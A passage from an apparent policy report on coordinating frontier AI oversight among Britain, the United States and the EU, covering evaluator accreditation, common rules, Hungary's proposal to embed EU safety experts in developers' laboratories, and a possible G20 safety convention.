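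The most serious objection is that a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can reward leniency with more work. Accreditation makes incompetence less likely but does not remove the incentive to be lenient. A public body could assign evaluators from the list and pay them from a fee charged to all developers, although developers now choose their own testers and might resist. The governments would also need to be able to remove an evaluator from the list quickly.

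### The same rules in all three places

Identical rules would remove many of the mismatches between the three systems. All three would use the same threshold of training computation to decide which models are covered, and a developer would have one deadline for reporting an incident. New York and California already come close to having identical rules.

But the two states had similar aims, and New York could adjust its bill before it became law. The EU would have to amend an act already in force, while Britain and the United States would have to pass laws that their current governments do not want. Even if all three adopted the same wording, they could enforce it differently, as Britain and the EU seem to have done with data protection.

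The governments could keep budgets and test questions out of the legislation and let technical bodies revise them each year, so that the same mistake isn't written into law in all three places. A common threshold would still need political agreement.

Aligning the least political rules would be more realistic. The UK, US and EU could, for example, use the same definition of an incident and the same reporting form, and leave penalties and limits on risk to each legislature.

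### European teams inside American laboratories

Hungary has proposed much deeper access than any other EU government. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper on regulating AI. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, describes its plan for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. They would join developers while they are still building and testing a model, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop its development.

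Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, pressed for the idea when EU ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. He welcomed similar suggestions from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants independent experts involved in development and testing. But Tanács said that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, and that European countries would be far more effective acting together than separately.

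The Commission has no clear power to send experts into a laboratory in California while a model is unfinished, let alone to stop the work. The EU would have to change its law to gain these powers, and even then an American company could keep the experts out and offer its model elsewhere. Tanács answers that a united Europe has more influence than any one country. This is true of access to the European market, but much less persuasive for research on a model that the company does not intend to sell there.

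Staffing would be another limit. Pisonero Hernández reports that the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. A team of five at each of six developers would take 30 of them, leaving about ten for other work, such as reading replies to requests for information.

Martino Lena worries instead that access alone would not help much while developers still define what counts as safe. An expert inside OpenAI would see how the company treats refusals in its tests, but would have no official standard to hold it to. The public list of choices could partly solve this by telling the experts which decisions to look for. The experts would also see evidence that no report contains, such as abandoned tests and warnings from staff.

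Politicians in the US and UK have had similar ideas. The SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside companies, and Andy Burnham has suggested embedding experts to verify safety claims. If all three plans went ahead separately, a developer might have to host three teams with different questions and security rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that companies will not want to give access in many different ways or repeat the same evaluation. One joint team could report the same facts to all three governments, and each government could act under its own law. The team itself would not need the power to stop a model, which is probably the part of Hungary's plan that Washington would find hardest to accept.

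### A convention under Britain's G20 presidency

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence with its November report, asking how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. The committee has not proposed a text for the convention. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it listed questions for the developers, including which common international requirements should be mandatory and how to prevent countries from competing to weaken their safety rules.

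The G20 usually works by consensus, and its declarations don't bind its members. Britain could use its G20 presidency to negotiate a text and then open a separate treaty for signature. The US president can ratify a formal treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The British government must lay it before Parliament, and the EU would normally need approval from both the Council and the European Parliament. All of this would be hard to finish in a year.

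American opposition is the main obstacle to a convention. President Trump has rejected a global scheme, and Butcher reports that he has instead presided over a self-regulation pact called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A convention without the United States would leave out the government that decided who could use or test American models in 2026.

Supporters can reply that a treaty may still be in force after the leaders who refused it have left office, and that the United States could join later. The G20 also includes China, whose developers make many of the leading open models. An agreement among Britain, the United States and the EU would not cover those developers, except when they sold in one of the three markets. But a text that all G20 members could accept would probably include less on testing than the Paris Call does.

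A narrower treaty might be more useful to testers. Its members could promise to report serious incidents to one another, protect shared test results, and give written notice and reasons before asking a developer to withhold a model from another member's institute. The last promise would have required the White House to tell British ministers why it was asking Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, though it would not have guaranteed AISI access.
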